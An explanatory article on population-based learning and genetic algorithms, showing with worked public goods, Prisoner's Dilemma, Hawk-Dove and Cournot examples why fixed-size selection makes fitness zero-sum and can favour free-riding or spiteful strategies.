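# Zero-sum reward in population-based learning, and why group success is hard to reward

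## How a population of agents learns by selection

Population-based learning is a family of machine-learning methods that improve many agents at once. Here, an agent is anything a computer can run on a task and grade, such as a list of moves for a robot, a rule for playing a game, or a neural network. These methods run all the agents, compare their results, copy the better ones and discard the worse ones. They also make small random changes to the copies so that the next round includes new agents to compare. Genetic algorithms, which date from the 1960s, are the best-known example. Population-based training, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, applies the same idea to neural networks that are also being trained in the usual way.

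Copying the best agents is simple when each agent faces its task alone. It is harder when agents affect one another's results, and harder still when the designer wants them to succeed as a group. A population normally has a fixed number of places, and every copy of one agent takes a place that a copy of another could have had, so agents compete for places even when they do well together.

### The loop of a genetic algorithm

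John Holland devised genetic algorithms as an abstraction of biological evolution. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, describes the simplest version, which begins with a population of N random bit strings, each encoding one candidate solution to a problem. In one of her examples, the problem is to steer a robot from an entrance to an exit in at most 100 moves. Each move (forward, backward, left or right) takes two bits, so a 200-bit string holds a complete route.

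The program then scores every string. For the robot, it follows each route to the end and counts the steps still separating the robot from the exit. Fewer steps give a higher score. The program then draws pairs of parents at random from the population, and a string's chance of being drawn rises with its score. Each parent goes back into the population after the draw, so a good string can become a parent several times and a poor one may never be drawn.

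Each pair of parents yields two offspring. With a set probability, the program cuts both parents at the same random point and swaps the tails, which is called crossover or recombination. Cutting 10000100 and 11111111 after the third bit gives 10011111 and 11100100. Without crossover, the offspring are exact copies of their parents. Mutation then gives every bit of the offspring a small chance, say one in a thousand, of flipping. Once there are N offspring, they replace the old population, and the program goes back to scoring. Each pass through this loop is a generation, and a run often takes 50 to 500 generations. The population improves because strings like those that scored well fill more and more of it, though no single string gets better.

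The strings can also encode behaviour towards other agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator nothing. Axelrod (1987), in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, evolved populations of 20 strategies to play this game repeatedly. Each strategy was a string of 70 letters, either C (cooperate) or D (defect). Sixty-four letters gave the move for each possible history of the last three rounds, and the other six supplied an imaginary history to use at the start, before three rounds had been played. In his first experiment, every strategy played 151 rounds against each of eight fixed opponents. Within 50 generations, the median strategy did as well as Tit for Tat, the winner of Axelrod's earlier tournaments,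 which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

Axelrod then removed the fixed opponents and had the 20 strategies play one another. A strategy's score now depended on the rest of the population, which selection changed every generation. In ten runs, cooperation typically fell at first, because few of the random strategies responded to it and defection scores best against an unresponsive player. After ten or twenty generations, cooperation began to rise as strategies that returned it met others like them and spread.

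### The same loop around ordinary training

Engineers usually train a neural network by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) in many small steps to improve a training objective. The outcome depends heavily on hyperparameters, which are settings that gradient descent doesn't adjust, such as the size of the steps. Finding good hyperparameters can take many trial runs. Population-based training searches for them by running a selection loop around the training.

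*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) describes a procedure with five operations. Each network trains for a while ("step"), and the program measures its performance ("eval"). Once a network has trained long enough since its last change ("ready"), the program compares it with the others. If it lags, the program replaces its weights and hyperparameters with those of a better network ("exploit"), then slightly alters the copied hyperparameters ("explore"). For networks that learned to play video games by trial and error, "long enough" meant between one and ten million steps of play. Under one of the rules tested, a network in the bottom 20 per cent copied a random member of the top 20 per cent. One way to explore was to multiply each copied hyperparameter by 1.2 or 0.8.

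This is recognisably a genetic algorithm, but it has no generations because each network goes through the cycle at its own pace. Inheritance also works differently, because a copy receives trained weights and so starts with everything the original has learned. In Mitchell's algorithm, offspring receive only pieces of the strings their parents began with.

Agents can be trained on one objective and selected by a different measure. Jaderberg and colleagues trained translation networks by gradient descent but used BLEU to decide which networks copied which others. BLEU is a standard measure of translation quality that gradient descent usually cannot optimise directly.

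Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, ran the procedure on eight language models at a time. A model in the bottom quarter gets altered hyperparameters if it trails the best of its peers by more than a set margin. If it trails by a wider margin, it also gets a stronger model's weights. On all four sets of tasks, the populations outperformed eight independent runs with the same computing budget. As in the 2017 experiments, each network worked on its tasks alone, and copying was the only link between members of the population. We can therefore infer little from either set of results about agents whose actions affect how well the others do.

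### Score and fitness

"Fitness" has two meanings in the literature. Engineers usually mean an evaluation score. Mitchell describes a fitness function that assigns each string a score, and Xu and colleagues use a model's score on a set of validation problems. Biologists mean reproductive success. R. A. Fisher measured it by the expected number of grandchildren in his 1930 explanation of sex ratios, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) treats as the start of the field.

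An agent's score, or payoff, is what it earns in the task or game, before any comparison with other agents. Its fitness is the expected number of copies it leaves in the next generation. The selection method is the rule that turns scores into fitness. Every selection method compares scores within a set of agents, called the selection pool.

In Axelrod's program, a strategy's number of matings depended on how its score compared with the population average. A strategy with an average score got one mating, a strategy one standard deviation above the average got two, and a strategy one standard deviation below it got none. Suppose the average is 400 points and the standard deviation is 50. A strategy that scores 450 gets two matings. In a population that averages 450, with the same standard deviation, it gets only one, so its fitness halves even though it plays and scores as well as before.

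Other selection methods draw the line from score to copies differently. Under the 20 per cent rule of Jaderberg and colleagues, a network that barely makes the top fifth is as likely to serve as the original for a copy as the best network of all. Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026), in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, study a smoother rule, in which agent *i* supplies the next copy with probability

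exp(F<sub>i</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(F<sub>j</sub>),

where F is the score (they call it fitness, as engineers do) and the sum runs over the whole population. An agent one point ahead of another is then about 2.7 times as likely to supply the copy. Each new copy in their model also deletes an existing agent, which keeps the population at a constant size.

Game theorists who study evolution often simplify by assuming that payoffs translate directly into reproduction. In the encyclopedia's treatment of the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, payoffs from the game add to an individual's base level of fitness. That is a reasonable assumption about animals that fight over food. In a computer, the designer chooses how an agent's points affect the number of copies made of it, and can change that rule without changing the game.

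### Copying others and learning from experience

A network in population-based training improves in two ways. While it trains, it learns from its own experience, as gradient descent makes the actions that led to good outcomes more likely. When it copies another network, it replaces what it has with what worked for that network. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) makes the same distinction for models of human behaviour. A player who learns by reinforcement rates each of its own actions and updates the ratings as outcomes come in. A player who imitates compares rewards among its neighbours and adopts the strategy of one who earns more. The review objects that imitation describes people poorly, because we see what others do but not necessarily what they earn. This objection matters little for population-based training, because the program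 that copies agents has all their scores.

Copying can produce orderly improvement even if the agents themselves are very simple. Under a rule called imitation of success, which *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) defines, an agent picks another at random and switches to that agent's type with a probability equal to its payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent needs no memory for this and no idea of how the population is doing. Yet across a large population the share π<sub>a</sub> of agents of type *a* changes at the rate

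π<sub>a</sub> (q<sub>a</sub> − v),

where q<sub>a</sub> is the expected payoff of that type and v is the average payoff of everyone. Types that earn more than the average spread, and the rest shrink. As the paper's title suggests, one can regard the whole population as the learner.

A genetic algorithm can model individual learning, by running on one agent's own strategies, or social learning, by running across agents so that they take strategies from one another. Vriend (2000), in *An Illustration of the Essential Difference between Individual and Social Learning*, used both variants to argue that the two kinds of learning lead agents to behave differently. He attributes this to the spite effect. When agents decide what to copy by comparing scores, an act that lowers an agent's own score can still be selected if it lowers the rivals' scores more.

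### A public goods game with four players

A social dilemma is a situation in which each participant's best choice leaves all of them worse off than they could have been. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a trade-off between collective welfare and individual utility. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the best-known two-player case. A common example for larger groups is the public goods game, in which each member may give up some of its own reward to produce a benefit that the whole group shares equally.

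Suppose four players each hold 1 unit. Each decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to keep the unit or put it into a common pot. The pot then doubles, and all four split it equally, whether or not they contributed. If everyone contributes, the pot grows from 4 to 8 and each player ends with 2. If nobody does, each still has 1. If three contribute, the pot grows from 3 to 6 and each player's share is 1.5. The three contributors end with 1.5 each, while the fourth player, who also kept the original unit, ends with 2.5. A player who takes a share of the benefit without contributing is called a free-rider.

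| Number of contributors | Each contributor ends with | Each free-rider ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | – | 8 |

Each contributed unit is doubled, so it raises the group's total by 1. But the contributor gets back only half a unit, so a player gains 0.5 by keeping the unit instead, whatever the others do. Four players who all reason this way keep their units and end with 1 each, instead of the 2 each they would have had if everyone had contributed.

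Wang and colleagues trained learning agents on a richer game with the same conflict, called Cleanup. Five players collect apples in a field, earning 1 point for each. The apples grow only while an aquifer elsewhere on the map stays clean enough. Cleaning it earns a player nothing, and a free-rider stays in the field to collect apples. The four-player game has no map and no passage of time. Its players choose only once, so it lacks the repeated meetings that rescued cooperation in Axelrod's second experiment, and a strategy such as Tit for Tat has no earlier move to respond to.

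Suppose a selection step follows the round with three contributors. The group earned 7 of a possible 8 units, and the three contributors produced the whole gain. Each of them scored 1.5, while the player who did not contribute scored 2.5. A selection step that copies the highest scorer would copy the player who did not contribute.

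## Why selection makes reward zero-sum

In the round with three contributors, the players scored 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Suppose a program now fills the four places in the next generation with copies of these players. It makes four copies in total, however it turns scores into copies. If the free-rider's expected number of copies is above one, the expected numbers for the other three must add up to less than three. Selection is zero-sum because the number of places is fixed, whatever game the agents played.

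### Expected copies add up to the number of places

Take N agents and N places to fill. Let p<sub>ik</sub> be the probability that agent *i* supplies the copy in place *k*. Exactly one agent supplies each copy, so for any one place these probabilities add up to 1 across the agents. An agent's fitness w<sub>i</sub> is the sum of its probabilities over all the places. The fitness of the whole population is therefore

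Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>ik</sub> = N.

Average fitness is always 1, and the deviations from it, w<sub>i</sub> − 1, always sum to zero.

This proof doesn't depend on the scores, which determine which agents get the copies but don't affect the total. It also doesn't depend on the program filling each place independently, so it still holds if, for example, no agent may supply more than two copies. If each offspring has two parents, as in Mitchell's genetic algorithm, we can credit each parent with half a copy and the sum is the same.

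*Triple equivalence for the emergence of biological intelligence* (2024) similarly splits reproduction into a part common to all agents and deviations that sum to zero, and describes the deviations as a zero-sum game. The common part can vary in that model, but it is fixed at 1 when there are N places for N agents.

Under proportionate selection, an agent's chance of supplying each copy equals its share of the total score, so its fitness, or expected number of copies, is N times its score divided by everyone's total. The four players scored 7 between them. Each contributor's fitness is 4 × 1.5 / 7 = 0.857, and the free-rider's is 4 × 2.5 / 7 = 1.429, so the four players' fitnesses add up to 4. Each player would have scored 2 if all four had contributed and 1 if nobody had, but its fitness would have been 1 in either case.

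If one of the three contributors keeps its unit instead, the scores become 1, 1, 2 and 2. The player that switched gains half a point, and its fitness rises from 0.857 to 1.333. The two remaining contributors lose 0.190 each in fitness and the original free-rider loses 0.095, which together equal the switcher's gain, apart from rounding. The switch lowers the group's total score by 1 point, but the total number of copies stays at four.

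Now suppose every player in the original round also gets 10 points for taking part. Each contributor scores 11.5 and the free-rider scores 12.5, for a total of 47. Fitness is 0.979 for each contributor and 1.064 for the free-rider, which still adds up to 4 across all players. The free-rider still leads by one point, but this makes a smaller difference in fitness because the program divides by a larger total.

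### The same result for shares of a population

Game theorists often follow types of agent instead of individuals, and ask what share of the population each type makes up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives the standard rule for players of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it works for any number of types. Let p<sub>i</sub> be the share of type *i* and W<sub>i</sub> its fitness in the biologist's sense, a base level plus its expected payoff from the game. Nothing requires these values to average 1. The population average is W̄ = Σ p<sub>i</sub>W<sub>i</sub>. In the next generation, type *i* has the share p<sub>i</sub>W<sub>i</sub> / W̄, so its share changes by

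p<sub>i</sub> (W<sub>i</sub> − W̄) / W̄.

Adding this up over all types gives zero, because Σ p<sub>i</sub>W<sub>i</sub> is W̄ by definition and the shares sum to 1. If the change in each generation is small, the same expression gives the share's rate of change in continuous time. Game theorists call that version the replicator equation, which the encyclopedia traces to papers by Taylor and Jonker in 1978 and Zeeman in 1979. The formula for imitation of success in the previous section is the same equation without the division by the average.

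In a large population with three contributors to every free-rider, contributors with the example's scores fall from 75 per cent of the population to 64.3 per cent in one generation. With the extra 10 points for everyone, they fall only to 73.4 per cent. The bonus acts like the encyclopedia's base level of fitness, which slows selection when it is high but doesn't change its direction.

Selection favours types that score above the population average, even when their spread lowers that average. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with random partners, cooperators score below average in any mixture, so defectors replace more of them every generation. With Axelrod's payoffs, the average score falls from 3 points when everyone cooperates to 1 when everyone defects.

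*Truncation selection and payoff distributions applied to the replicator equation* (Bauch and Morsky, 2016) lists five simplifying assumptions behind the equation: complete mixing, an infinite population, asexual reproduction, proportional selection and mean payoffs (every agent of a type gets that type's average). The paper relaxes the last two, and both matter below. The changes in shares sum to zero without any of these assumptions, because shares always add up to 1.

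### What each selection method does with a gain

Selection methods differ in what happens when every agent gains equally and in whether the size of one agent's lead counts. Lichocki and two co-authors compared the five methods that researchers use most often in computer simulations of evolution.

- Proportionate selection draws parents in proportion to their scores.
- Rank selection sorts the agents from worst to best and draws them in proportion to their positions.
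- Truncation-proportionate selection keeps only the best-scoring fraction of the population and draws from it in proportion to score.
- Truncation-uniform selection keeps the same fraction but gives every survivor an equal chance.
- Tournament selection picks a few agents at random and copies the one with the highest score, then repeats this for each place.

The table applies each of these to the four players, along with the exponential rule that Borghi and colleagues study, which engineers call Boltzmann selection. Truncation here keeps the best half, so the free-rider survives along with one contributor chosen at random. Each tournament has two entrants, which can be the same agent. Under rank selection, tied agents each get the average of their positions. Each cell gives a contributor's fitness and then the free-rider's.

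| Selection method | Original scores | 10 more points for everyone | 10 more points for the free-rider only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate | 0.857 / 1.429 | 0.979 / 1.064 | 0.353 / 2.941 |
| Rank | 0.800 / 1.600 | 0.800 / 1.600 | 0.800 / 1.600 |
| Truncation-proportionate | 0.500 / 2.500 | 0.639 / 2.083 | 0.143 / 3.571 |
| Truncation-uniform | 0.667 / 2.000 | 0.667 / 2.000 | 0.667 / 2.000 |
| Tournament of two | 0.750 / 1.750 | 0.750 / 1.750 | 0.750 / 1.750 |
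| Exponential | 0.700 / 1.901 | 0.700 / 1.901 | 0.000 / 4.000 |

In every cell, the copies of the three contributors and the one free-rider add up to 4, apart from rounding, so a gain that everyone shares never produces an extra copy. Such a gain narrows the differences in fitness under the two proportionate methods and has no effect under the other four. A reward shared by the whole selection pool therefore provides no basis for selecting one member over another.

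In the last column, a one-point lead brings the same number of copies as an eleven-point lead under rank, truncation-uniform and tournament selection, because these methods use only the order of the scores. Under proportionate selection, a bigger lead brings more copies, and under the exponential rule it brings nearly all of them.

Multiplying every score by the same number is another kind of common gain. It cancels out under both proportionate methods and doesn't change the order of scores, so five of the six methods give the same result as before. Under the exponential rule, however, making all scores ten times as large raises the free-rider's lead from 1 point to 10, and the free-rider takes almost all the places. Changing the units of the score therefore changes how harsh selection is under this rule.

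### Cooperation under five selection methods

If only the order of scores counts, a helpful act with a large benefit may spread no better than one with a small benefit. Lichocki, Floreano and Keller (2013), in *Selection methods regulate evolution of cooperation in digital evolution*, tested this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator loses C and its partner gains a larger amount B. With probability r, called the assortment or relatedness of the population, an agent met a partner of its own type. Otherwise it met a random member of the population.

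Each simulated population had 1,000 agents, each with a single gene for cooperation or defection. All of them started as defectors, and each copy had a one in a thousand chance of switching type. The cost was fixed at 1, while the benefit ranged from 1.1 to 5 and r from 0 to 1, for a total of 2,040 combinations. Each combination ran 30 times for 1,000 generations under each of 11 versions of the five methods. The recorded result was the share of cooperators over the last hundred generations.

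They also derived the conditions under which a few cooperators can spread among defectors, and vice versa. Here t is the fraction of the population that truncation keeps, and s is the number of entrants per tournament.

| Selection method | Cooperation spreads among defectors if | Defection spreads among cooperators if |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionate | r > C/B | r < C/B |
| Rank | r > 1/2 | r < 1/2 |
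| Truncation-proportionate | r > tC/B | r < 1 − tB/(B + C) |
| Truncation-uniform | r > t | r < 1 − t |
| Tournament | r > 1/s | r < 1 − 1/s |

The thresholds for cooperation are easy to derive. The authors shift the payoffs so that none is negative. In a population of defectors, nearly everyone then meets a defector and scores C. A rare cooperator scores B if it meets another cooperator, which happens with probability r, and 0 otherwise. Its average score is therefore rB, and under proportionate selection it spreads if rB is greater than C.

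In a tournament, a cooperator has one of the best scores in the population or one of the worst, depending on which agent it met. An agent enters s tournaments per generation on average. A cooperator that met another cooperator wins essentially all of them and leaves about s copies, while one that met a defector leaves none. If r is the probability that it met another cooperator, its expected number of copies is rs, and it spreads if rs is greater than 1. The benefit B has to be larger than C for the cooperator to win, but how much larger makes no difference.

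The simulations closely matched this. Larger benefits produced more cooperation in the four of 11 versions that used the two proportionate methods, and had no effect in the other seven. Raising the benefit from 2 to 5 lowers the assortment needed for cooperation from 0.5 to 0.2 under proportionate selection, but leaves it at 0.5 with tournaments of two. More assortment produced more cooperation under every method, and no method lets cooperation spread at r = 0.

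Harsh selection helps cooperators get started. With tournaments of five, or truncation-uniform selection that keeps only the best fifth, cooperators can spread once r exceeds 0.2, whatever the benefit, because a few cooperators that happen to meet one another score so well that they take many places. But defectors can also spread among cooperators under these methods when r is below 0.8, so the two types coexist when r is between 0.2 and 0.8.

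Mild truncation-uniform selection has the opposite effect. If the best 80 per cent survive, each with an equal chance of being copied, then according to the formulas neither type can spread among the other when r is between 0.2 and 0.8, so whichever type is already established stays. Cooperation was low in that range partly because every run began with defectors. Lichocki and colleagues also note that populations were unstable under the harshest truncation when r was between 0.25 and 0.5, because so few agents became parents that chance had a large influence.

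These agents had no memory and could not respond to what a partner did. Where agents play repeatedly, the sharpness of selection may matter less. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* describes a simulation of 100 agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a single exponent controls how strongly score differences affect reproduction. As the exponent rose from 0.5 to 10, average cooperation stayed between 0.73 and 0.82 with no steady trend. This evidence is weak because each setting had only eight runs, and results at one of the strong-selection settings varied widely. The simulation also changed only the steepness of one selection rule, which is a smaller change than replacing proportionate selection with a tournament.

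### Selection methods and equilibria

People also use evolution to search for a game's Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Some games have an equilibrium in which a population contains two types in fixed proportions, and both types earn the same payoff. Whether a population reaches this equilibrium can depend on the selection method.

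The Hawk-Dove game is a standard example, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives its payoffs. Two animals compete for a resource. Hawks fight until one of them is injured, Doves share, and a Dove retreats from a Hawk. If the resource is worth 2 points and an injury subtracts 4, two Hawks average −1 each, two Doves get 1 each, and a Hawk that meets a Dove gets 2 while the Dove gets 0. The equilibrium is half Hawks and half Doves.

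Suppose a large population has 49 per cent Hawks and each agent scores its type's average. Hawks score 0.53 and Doves 0.51. Proportionate selection makes a small correction, raising the share of Hawks to 49.96 per cent. Truncation that keeps the best half selects all of the Hawks and only a few Doves as parents, because every Hawk ranks above every Dove, so the next generation is 98 per cent Hawks. Doves now score better, and their share doubles each generation from 2 per cent until it reaches 64 per cent, which overshoots in the other direction. The population never settles, because truncation makes a large correction even when the lead is tiny.

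*A game-theoretic and dynamical-systems analysis of selection methods in coevolution* (Ficici, Melnik and Pollack, 2005) examines simple games with mixed equilibria of this kind. Under proportionate selection, every state that attracts the population is a Nash equilibrium. Truncation, linear ranking, tournament selection and two related schemes failed to reach the mixed equilibrium, whatever their settings. Instead, populations settled at points that game theory does not justify, cycled or behaved chaotically. Boltzmann selection reached the equilibrium only when selection was weak enough.

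So an engineer who wants selection to find an equilibrium has a reason to prefer proportionate selection, while one who only wants the best performer on a fixed task has less reason to care. All these methods produce the same total number of copies but divide them differently, and in a game that division changes the opponents the next generation faces.

### Scores can rise together

Fitness is zero-sum whether or not the task itself is. The four players can end a round with 4 units between them or with 8, and average fitness is 1 in both cases. A designer who tracks only fitness, or only ranks, cannot tell these outcomes apart.

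*Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2026) addresses this problem in a population of language-model agents that differ only in their written instructions. The agents negotiate over three items, and both sides score zero if they fail to agree, so a deal can leave both better off. Each generation adds a few new agents and removes the same number, with lower-ranked agents more likely to be removed. The paper notes that scores against current rivals can't establish progress, because when all the agents improve, their opponents do too. The researchers therefore also test every agent against a fixed panel of opponents, and use those results only to measure progress.

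Their warning applies most strongly to ranks, which have the same average however well the population plays. In a negotiation, the average score could rise if more pairs reached a deal, but it would be hard to tell whether the agents had become more skilled or just easier to deal with. The fixed panel also has a weakness, because its average can rise just from selection removing the worst of the original agents. Chong and colleagues therefore count a run as training only if the final average is higher than the best original agent's score.

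Bacteria can evolve to compete better while producing fewer cells as a group. Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, discusses a long-running experiment in which bacteria have evolved in flasks for more than 70,000 generations. In the published comparison she cites, evolved bacteria generally outnumbered their ancestors when the two competed in one flask. But a flask of only evolved bacteria yielded fewer cells than a flask of only ancestors, partly because the evolved cells were larger.

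### Competition for places without harm

Zero-sum fitness doesn't by itself give an agent any way to hurt the others. In Mitchell's robot example, one route's success lowers the expected number of copies of every other route, but it doesn't affect where the others end up. A route can gain copies only by getting closer to the exit, which is what the designer wants. The same was true of the networks in the population-based training experiments, which could gain copies only by doing what the designer wanted.

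An agent can gain from harming rivals only when its actions affect their scores. This is true in the public goods game, because a player who keeps its unit lowers what everyone else receives. Whether selection then favours harm depends on how much the harmful act lowers the agent's own score and on who is in the selection pool.

### Pass marks and populations that can grow

The proof that fitness sums to N assumed a fixed number of places, N. Van Valen's *Evolution as a Zero-Sum Game for Energy* makes a similar assumption about nature. It argues that the energy available to a set of interacting organisms is roughly constant, so competition among them is zero-sum. A computer program could instead make two copies of every agent that reaches a fixed pass mark, however many do.

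With a pass mark of 1.2 points, all four players in the round with three contributors pass, and the population grows from four to eight. Because the number of places is no longer fixed, one player's success doesn't take a copy from another, and a gain that everyone shares can produce more copies for everyone. The free-rider's extra point earns it no extra copies, since everyone who passes gets the same number. If nobody contributes, each player scores 1, nobody passes and the population dies out.

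This protects contributors only if they pass and the population is free to grow. When two players contribute, they score 1 each and the free-riders score 2, so only the free-riders pass and get copies. If the program still has four places and refills them with copies of whoever passes, the two free-riders get two copies each on average. The total is again 4, so one agent can gain copies only if another loses them.

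Shares of a population are zero-sum even when the population grows. Kokko works through three cases in which two strains start with a million individuals each and the newer strain's growth factor is 1.7 times the older's. In the first, the older strain doubles to 2 million and the newer reaches 3.4 million. In the second, the older stays at 1 million and the newer reaches 1.7 million. In the third, the total cannot exceed 2 million, so the older shrinks to 740,740 and the newer grows to 1,259,260. Only the third case is zero-sum in numbers, but in all three the newer strain's share rises from 50 to 63 per cent.

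If the total stays capped, the older strain eventually disappears. Kokko points out that each remaining individual then leaves one descendant on average instead of 1.7, because it now competes only with others just as good. The average is one in every capped population.

In *Redefining Fitness*, Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025) write a type's fitness as a factor common to all types, multiplied by a term that depends on the type. The common factor cancels when types are compared, so it affects how fast the whole population grows but not each type's share. Growth and shares are harder to separate when crowding affects some types more than others. *Density-dependent selection and the limits of relative fitness* (2018) notes that relative fitness may then depend on population density, and that selection can in turn change the density.

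Which of these measures matters depends on what the designer does with the population. If the program picks one agent at random at the end of a run, the chance of getting a contributor is the contributors' share of the population, however large the population has grown. The program also has to run and score every agent, and four agents that double every generation become 4,096 after ten. The designer eventually has to limit the number of places, and from then on expected copies again sum to a fixed total.

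## When selection rewards harming others

A player that keeps its unit in the public goods game raises its own score by half a point, and the harm to the others is a side effect. Selection can also favour an act that lowers the agent's own score if it lowers its rivals' scores more, which is called the spite effect. For example, if an act lowers the agent's score by 1 point and each rival's by 4, the agent gains 3 points relative to each of them, and a program that compares their scores will make more copies of it.

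Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, trace the idea to the evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton, who asked in 1970 whether an animal would ever harm itself to do greater harm to another. The economist Mark Schaffer applied Hamilton's answer to competing firms in 1989. Vallee and Yildizoglu (2007), in *Convergence in Finite Cournot Oligopoly with Social and Individual Learning*, quote Schaffer's statement that selection favours a spiteful trait if it reduces its bearer's fitness by less than it reduces the average fitness of the rest of the population. For agents in a program, the same comparison applies to scores instead of biological fitness.

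Suppose an act costs an agent c points and costs the other N − 1 agents in its selection pool H points in total. They lose H/(N − 1) each on average, so the agent gains ground on them if

H/(N − 1) > c.

With c = 1 and H = 12, the agent ends 3 points ahead of the average rival in a pool of 4, level in a pool of 13, and behind in any larger pool. This is why Hamilton concluded that spite needs a fairly small population.

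Helping others lowers an agent's score relative to theirs. If an act lowers the agent's own score by 1 point and raises the others' scores by 12 points in total, the agent loses 1 + 12/(N − 1) points relative to the average rival. In a pool of 4 agents, that is 5 points: 1 from the drop in its own score and 4 from the rise in its rivals' average score.

### Relative payoff as the selected objective

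An agent's relative payoff is its score minus the average score of the other agents in its selection pool. For agent *i* with score s<sub>i</sub>, it is

r<sub>i</sub> = s<sub>i</sub> − (1/(N − 1)) Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> s<sub>j</sub>.

Relative payoffs add up to zero over the whole pool, because each score appears once with full weight and N − 1 times with a weight of −1/(N − 1). Replacing score with relative payoff therefore makes any game zero-sum. If the two players in Axelrod's Prisoner's Dilemma form the whole pool, their relative payoffs are 0 whether they both cooperate or both defect, even though each scores 2 points more when both cooperate. A lone defector has a relative payoff of 5 and its partner has −5.

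Under proportionate selection, an agent's expected number of copies is above one exactly when its relative payoff is positive. Vallee and Yildizoglu subtract the average of the whole population, including the agent itself, which moves every relative payoff slightly closer to zero but never changes its sign. They credit Schaffer with observing that strategies that survive this kind of selection are Nash equilibria of a "beat the average" game. A strategy that holds its rivals back leaves more copies whether or not the agent is trying to beat anyone.

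### A market with two firms

Economists have studied the spite effect mostly in the Cournot model of competition. Each firm decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms have the same constant cost per unit, and their margin, the price minus that cost, is 12 minus their total output. Each firm's profit is its output times the margin.

If both firms produce 4 units, the margin is 4 and each earns 16. A firm that moves alone to 3 or 5 earns 15, so neither can do better by changing its own output, and (4, 4) is the Nash equilibrium. But when one firm moves to 5, the margin falls to 3 and its rival, still producing 4, earns 12. The firm that moved has lost 1 point and its rival has lost 4, so a program that copies the higher earner will copy the firm that moved.

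| Outputs | Margin per unit | First firm earns | Second firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 and 4 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| 5 and 5 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 and 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 and 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 and 6 | −1 | −7 | −6 |

The same thing happens once both firms produce 5. A firm that moves to 6 loses 4 points, but its rival loses 5. The drift ends at (6, 6), where neither firm makes a profit. A firm that moves to 7 loses more than its rival does. A firm that cuts back to 5 earns 5 points, but its rival earns 6, so selection favours the rival.

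The algebra shows why the drift ends at 6. For outputs q<sub>1</sub> and q<sub>2</sub>, the difference between the two profits is

(q<sub>1</sub> − q<sub>2</sub>)(12 − q<sub>1</sub> − q<sub>2</sub>) = (12q<sub>1</sub> − q<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>) − (12q<sub>2</sub> − q<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>).

The first bracket on the right depends only on the first firm's output, and it is largest when that output is 6. So a firm gets its highest relative payoff by producing 6, whatever its rival produces. But if the rival produces 4, the firm would earn more by producing 4 than by producing 6.

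Economists call (6, 6) the competitive or Walrasian equilibrium. We would expect it if each firm took the price as given and expanded until the price just covered the cost of another unit. Buyers do best here, since total output is 12 instead of 8 and they pay no more than cost. For a designer who wants the firms to do well, it is worse than both the Nash outcome and the 18 points each they could earn by each producing only 3.

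### Stability in a finite population

An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that a rare mutant cannot displace once everyone uses it. The standard definition assumes a very large population, in which a mutant and an ordinary member face nearly the same mix of opponents. Every such strategy is also a Nash equilibrium.

This assumption fails when there are only two firms. The firm that moved to 5 faces a rival producing 4, while that rival faces a firm producing 5. Schaffer's 1988 definition for finite populations allows for this difference. According to Vallee and Yildizoglu, it requires that when a single mutant appears, every other agent earns at least as much as the mutant. An output of 4 fails this test because a mutant producing 5 earns 15 and its rival earns 12. An output of 6 passes, although it isn't a Nash equilibrium. Either firm could raise its profit by producing less, but its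 rival would gain more, so copying the more profitable firm would not spread the cut.

Vallee and Yildizoglu credit Schaffer (1989) and Vega-Redondo (1997) with the general result that, for identical firms in one Cournot market, only the competitive output is stable in this sense. The result covers one mutant at a time, but a genetic algorithm can mutate several strategies in the same generation. The competitive output is still stable if the mutants all change their output in the same way, but it may not be if they change it in different ways.

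Suppose three firms in the market above each produce the competitive output of 4. If one mutates to 5 and another to 2, total output is 11 and the margin is 1. The firms then earn 5, 2 and 4, so the one producing 5 earns the most. But if the other two copy it, total output rises to 15 and all three make losses, which gives lower outputs the advantage again. Vallee and Yildizoglu warn that such cases are very hard to analyse in general, but we should expect outputs to fluctuate around the competitive level in a simulation with frequent mutation.

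### Copying between firms and learning inside a firm

In 2000, Vriend compared social and individual learning in a Cournot market. For social learning, a single genetic algorithm ran across the firms, and for individual learning, each firm had its own. Social learning led to the competitive outcome and individual learning to the Nash outcome.

The two versions select from different pools. Under social learning, the program compares the 15 points of the firm that moved to 5 with the 12 points of its rival, and the larger output spreads. Under individual learning, it compares the 15 points a firm earned by producing 5 with the 16 points the same firm earned by producing 4. The smaller output spreads, because the comparison leaves out the harm to the rival. *On Two Types of GA-Learning* (2002) argues that this distinction matters for a general class of problems and that researchers often overlook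 it.

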